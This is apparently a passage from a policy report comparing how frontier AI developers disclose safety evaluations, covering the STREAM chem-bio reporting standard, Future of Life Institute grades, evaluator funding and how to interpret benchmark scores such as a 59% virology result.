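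The grades involve a lot of judgement. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and not every reviewer graded every section. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could test its models thoroughly without doing either.

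xAI's results depended heavily on what each survey measured. The company scored about 80% in the automated part of *AI Transparency Atlas*, among the best of any provider, but was joint last in Stanford's index and got an F from the Future of Life Institute. The three projects looked at different evidence, and the institute's grade is more recent, but their criteria also differed. *AI Transparency Atlas* measured whether a company's documents covered a subject, while the institute's reviewers judged the quality of the work. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, which had no data on whether its models could automate AI research. A developer can evidently cover most of the subjects on a survey's list and still leave out important tests.

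### Who ran the tests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran and paid for them. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly across the cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to test. This funding doesn't make their results wrong, but readers would want to know about it when a card lists "external testing".

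The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had the same concern. They found that almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Such a review could mean an outsider checking the company's own tests rather than running a few new ones. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may provide some of this checking, though they mainly assess whether a developer follows its own framework.

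In 2025, Staufer and colleagues proposed a format called "Audit Cards" for recording the circumstances of an evaluation. According to McCaslin and colleagues, these circumstances include limits on the evaluators' computing power or access to data, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. METR's account of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5 shows why such a record is useful. It mentions the ten-day limit and the lack of any alignment assessment, whereas someone who knew only that METR had tested the model could easily assume it had checked far more.

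### The STREAM standard

The surveys so far mostly show whether developers mention a subject, but to compare two models, a reader also has to know how each developer ran its test. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about benchmarks for chemical or biological risk. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They chose this subject first because security and law enforcement agencies have long studied chemical and biological misuse, and because there seems to be more agreement than elsewhere on which capabilities would be worrying.

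The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

1. **Relevance to a threat.** The developer explains what danger the test is about and which results would suggest that the model has the capability or lacks it, and gives a sample question with an answer.
2. **Construction and scoring.** The report covers the number and type of questions, how the developer created the marking criteria, and who or what marked the answers.
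3. **Elicitation.** The developer identifies the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and what testers did to get the best performance out of it.
4. **Performance.** The report gives averages or maximum scores, the uncertainty around them, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
5. **Baseline.** The developer compares the model with people and describes who they were, or explains why it used another comparison.
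6. **Interpretation.** The developer states its conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how it expects future models to perform, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Under McCaslin and colleagues' scoring guide, a report can satisfy a criterion fully or partially. It can also get credit for leaving out details that would be dangerous to publish, if the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a statement from that body. This deals quite well with the objection that more transparency would help attackers, provided that the independent body has time to review the details.

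STREAM assesses how well a developer describes a test, not whether the test is good. A developer who perfectly described a useless benchmark could meet nearly all the criteria, but readers would then have the information to see that it was useless.

### How three reports compared

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three predate the standard and were among the most detailed available. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human-marked and model-marked tests, so the comparison counted 23.

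Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partially met by at least one test in the three reports, but no single test came close to meeting 16. OpenAI's best-described benchmark met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, while another in the same report met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best-described test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

The reports also had different gaps. All three included versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Google DeepMind showed the uncertainty around its score but gave no human result for comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human result but did not show the uncertainty, so each company could improve its next report by including what the others did.

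None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues singled out three of these:

- **Sample questions.** Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions on "bioweapons knowledge" without an example, so readers can't tell whether it asks for textbook facts or for practical planning. A developer could print one question with the name of the pathogen removed.
- **Full details of elicitation.** A model's score can change a lot with the prompts, tools and computing time that testers give it. Developers may keep these details back because they are commercially valuable or could help attackers.
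- **What would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI had set some indicative ones internally. But no report specified what combination of results would have led the company to a higher risk rating.

The last omission seems the most serious, because a developer can explain away almost any score if it hasn't said in advance which results would worry it. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a rigid rule. They suggest that a company publish an indicative set of worrying results before testing, which it could later revise.

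Three reports are a very small sample, and newer ones may well be better. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. They had all helped to write STREAM, so they were hardly neutral about its value, but they sent their assessments to the three companies and considered the companies' objections.

### What a score of 59% means

If a system card reports only that a new model scored 59% on a virology test, the result could be alarming or meaningless, even though it looks like a mediocre exam score.

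The meaning of a score depends first on the format of the questions. If each question has five options and one right answer, a model that guesses will score about 20%. If one or more of the five options may be correct and the model must pick all the correct ones, there are 31 possible answers and guessing will score about 3%. A score of 59% is much more impressive on the second kind of test.

The fewer questions a test has, the more luck could affect the score. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 33 questions, as in Anthropic's private test, a score of 59% has a margin of about 17 percentage points, so the model's underlying ability could plausibly be between 42% and 76%. With 300 questions, the range would be between 53% and 65%. A five-point lead for one model over another would mean little on the shorter test.

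Readers also need to know how people score on the same tests. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but gave little idea of how capable the model was. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. Reed and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison too, since the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

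Safeguards can also lower a score. A model that refuses to discuss viruses may score badly on questions it could have answered, and a user who gets round the refusals would have a much more capable assistant than the score implies. The interpretation of a 59% score therefore depends on whether safeguards were active during the test.

The 59% figure comes from OpenAI's o3 report, in which o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to choose a single answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, where they had to select all the correct answers. o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The easier format probably hid the improvement because both models were near the highest score it could usefully measure. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

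This matters beyond a single model card because the Frontier Model Forum's relative capability assessment and the EU code's exception for "similarly safe" models both depend on comparing a new model's scores with an older one's. On the single-answer version, o3 would have looked no more capable in virology than o1. A developer who wanted that result could get it by choosing the easier format, without falsifying anything.

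### Templates for evaluation results

Dhar and colleagues' EvalCards are one attempt to make results easier to read. They fit the main facts about a model's evaluation into a short form, with fields for safety tests and third-party risk assessments, so a blank field is easy to notice. STREAM covers each test in much more detail, and a developer could sensibly use both.

The similarly named Evaluation Cards come from EvalEval, the research coalition that also produced Reuel and colleagues' study. Its website gathers results that developers and outsiders have already published. EvalEval's *A reporting layer* covers 134,652 scores, counted by model, benchmark and metric, and 92% of them come from third parties. The proportions are nearly reversed in system cards, where developers ran most of the tests. Outsiders do a lot of testing, but much of it is missing from the document a buyer or regulator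 is likely to read.

The site checks whether each score includes the settings needed to repeat the test. It reports that 78% of scores lack at least one, most often the maximum answer length or the settings that control how the model chooses its words. A guide on the same site says that only about 3% of scores have complete documentation. The two figures do not match, so the pages presumably count differently. On either figure, most published scores would be hard to reproduce. The settings can also change the result. Results diverged between variants of the set-up in 475 (about 17%) of the 2,761 groups of scores that EvalEval could compare.

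It is uncertain whether developers will fill in these templates themselves. Dhar and colleagues completed their own sample card, and EvalEval collects results without waiting for companies to submit them. Among earlier proposals, Reuel and colleagues report that model and system cards have become more or less standard, but templates for describing training data have been less successful. This is probably because companies worry about revealing that they used some of the data unlawfully. A template for test results carries less of this legal risk, which may help, but developers still gain little by publishing unflattering comparisons.

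### What a missing result means

All these surveys depend mainly on what companies make public. A developer may have run a test but not reported it because the result was dull, embarrassing or dangerous to publish. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, it said it had already tested the model internally, but a survey carried out that week would have recorded none of those tests.

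The Future of Life Institute admits that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice. Its grade for Mistral may be an example. The institute found that Mistral had not published a safety framework, and gave it the lowest score of the nine companies. But Mistral signed the EU code, which requires it to send a framework to the AI Office. The code does not always require it to publish even a summary, so Mistral could have a framework that reviewers never saw. If so, they might still give it a low grade for information sharing, but the F for its safety framework would be less certain.

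A low survey score is better evidence of how much a developer reports than of how much it tests. The scores are still useful because a city or a small company can rely only on results it can see. EvalEval warns users of its site that "absence of a result is not evidence of safety". A missing result isn't evidence of danger either, so a buyer who finds one should ask the developer about it before drawing a conclusion.

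The surveys are also hard to check against one another because they cover different subjects. Reuel and colleagues left out joint testing with bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute because it covered subjects outside their seven, such as biosecurity. A developer could spend a year on biological tests and still score zero in their study. STREAM has the opposite gap, since its first version does not cover bias or energy use.

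### Whether developers should put severe risks first

A developer could accept these figures and still defend its priorities. Skilled testers are scarce, and a mistake over biological weapons could kill thousands of people and be impossible to reverse. OpenAI uses similar reasoning in its Preparedness Framework to limit its tracked categories to severe harm. Reuel and colleagues' results also suggest a sensible division of work. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it for bias, and outside researchers already do so in detail, but usually only the developer can test a version without safeguards. On this view, the developer should concentrate on the tests nobody else can run.

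This is a good argument for not requiring every developer to repeat published bias tests, but it also implies that developers should report what only they know. Without a company's help, outsiders can't work out how much energy it used to train a model or what it paid its content moderators. Reporting these facts takes some work from accountants and engineers but very little from virologists. Yet the table shows the steepest decline in reporting on environmental costs, and labour conditions hardly appear at all.

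The argument also depends on developers having identified the severe risks correctly. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute criticised developers' "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and the lack of any discussion of how they choose risks. The reviewer thought the prevailing focus was out of touch with real risks, including death. The institute cites a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. Courts have yet to decide many of these claims, but if they are true, a model could contribute to many deaths without meeting California's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

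Developers have a better answer to this criticism than to the one about energy, because some of them do test how models respond to users in distress. But these tests fall outside their frameworks for catastrophic risk, so a company can drop them more easily than tests its framework requires, as OpenAI did with persuasion.

Developers who put severe risks first have not reported on them especially well either. The three reports that Reed and colleagues examined covered biological and chemical weapons, the subject on which companies, governments and safety researchers agree most. Even on this subject, none of the reports included a sample question or specified what results would have changed the company's conclusion.
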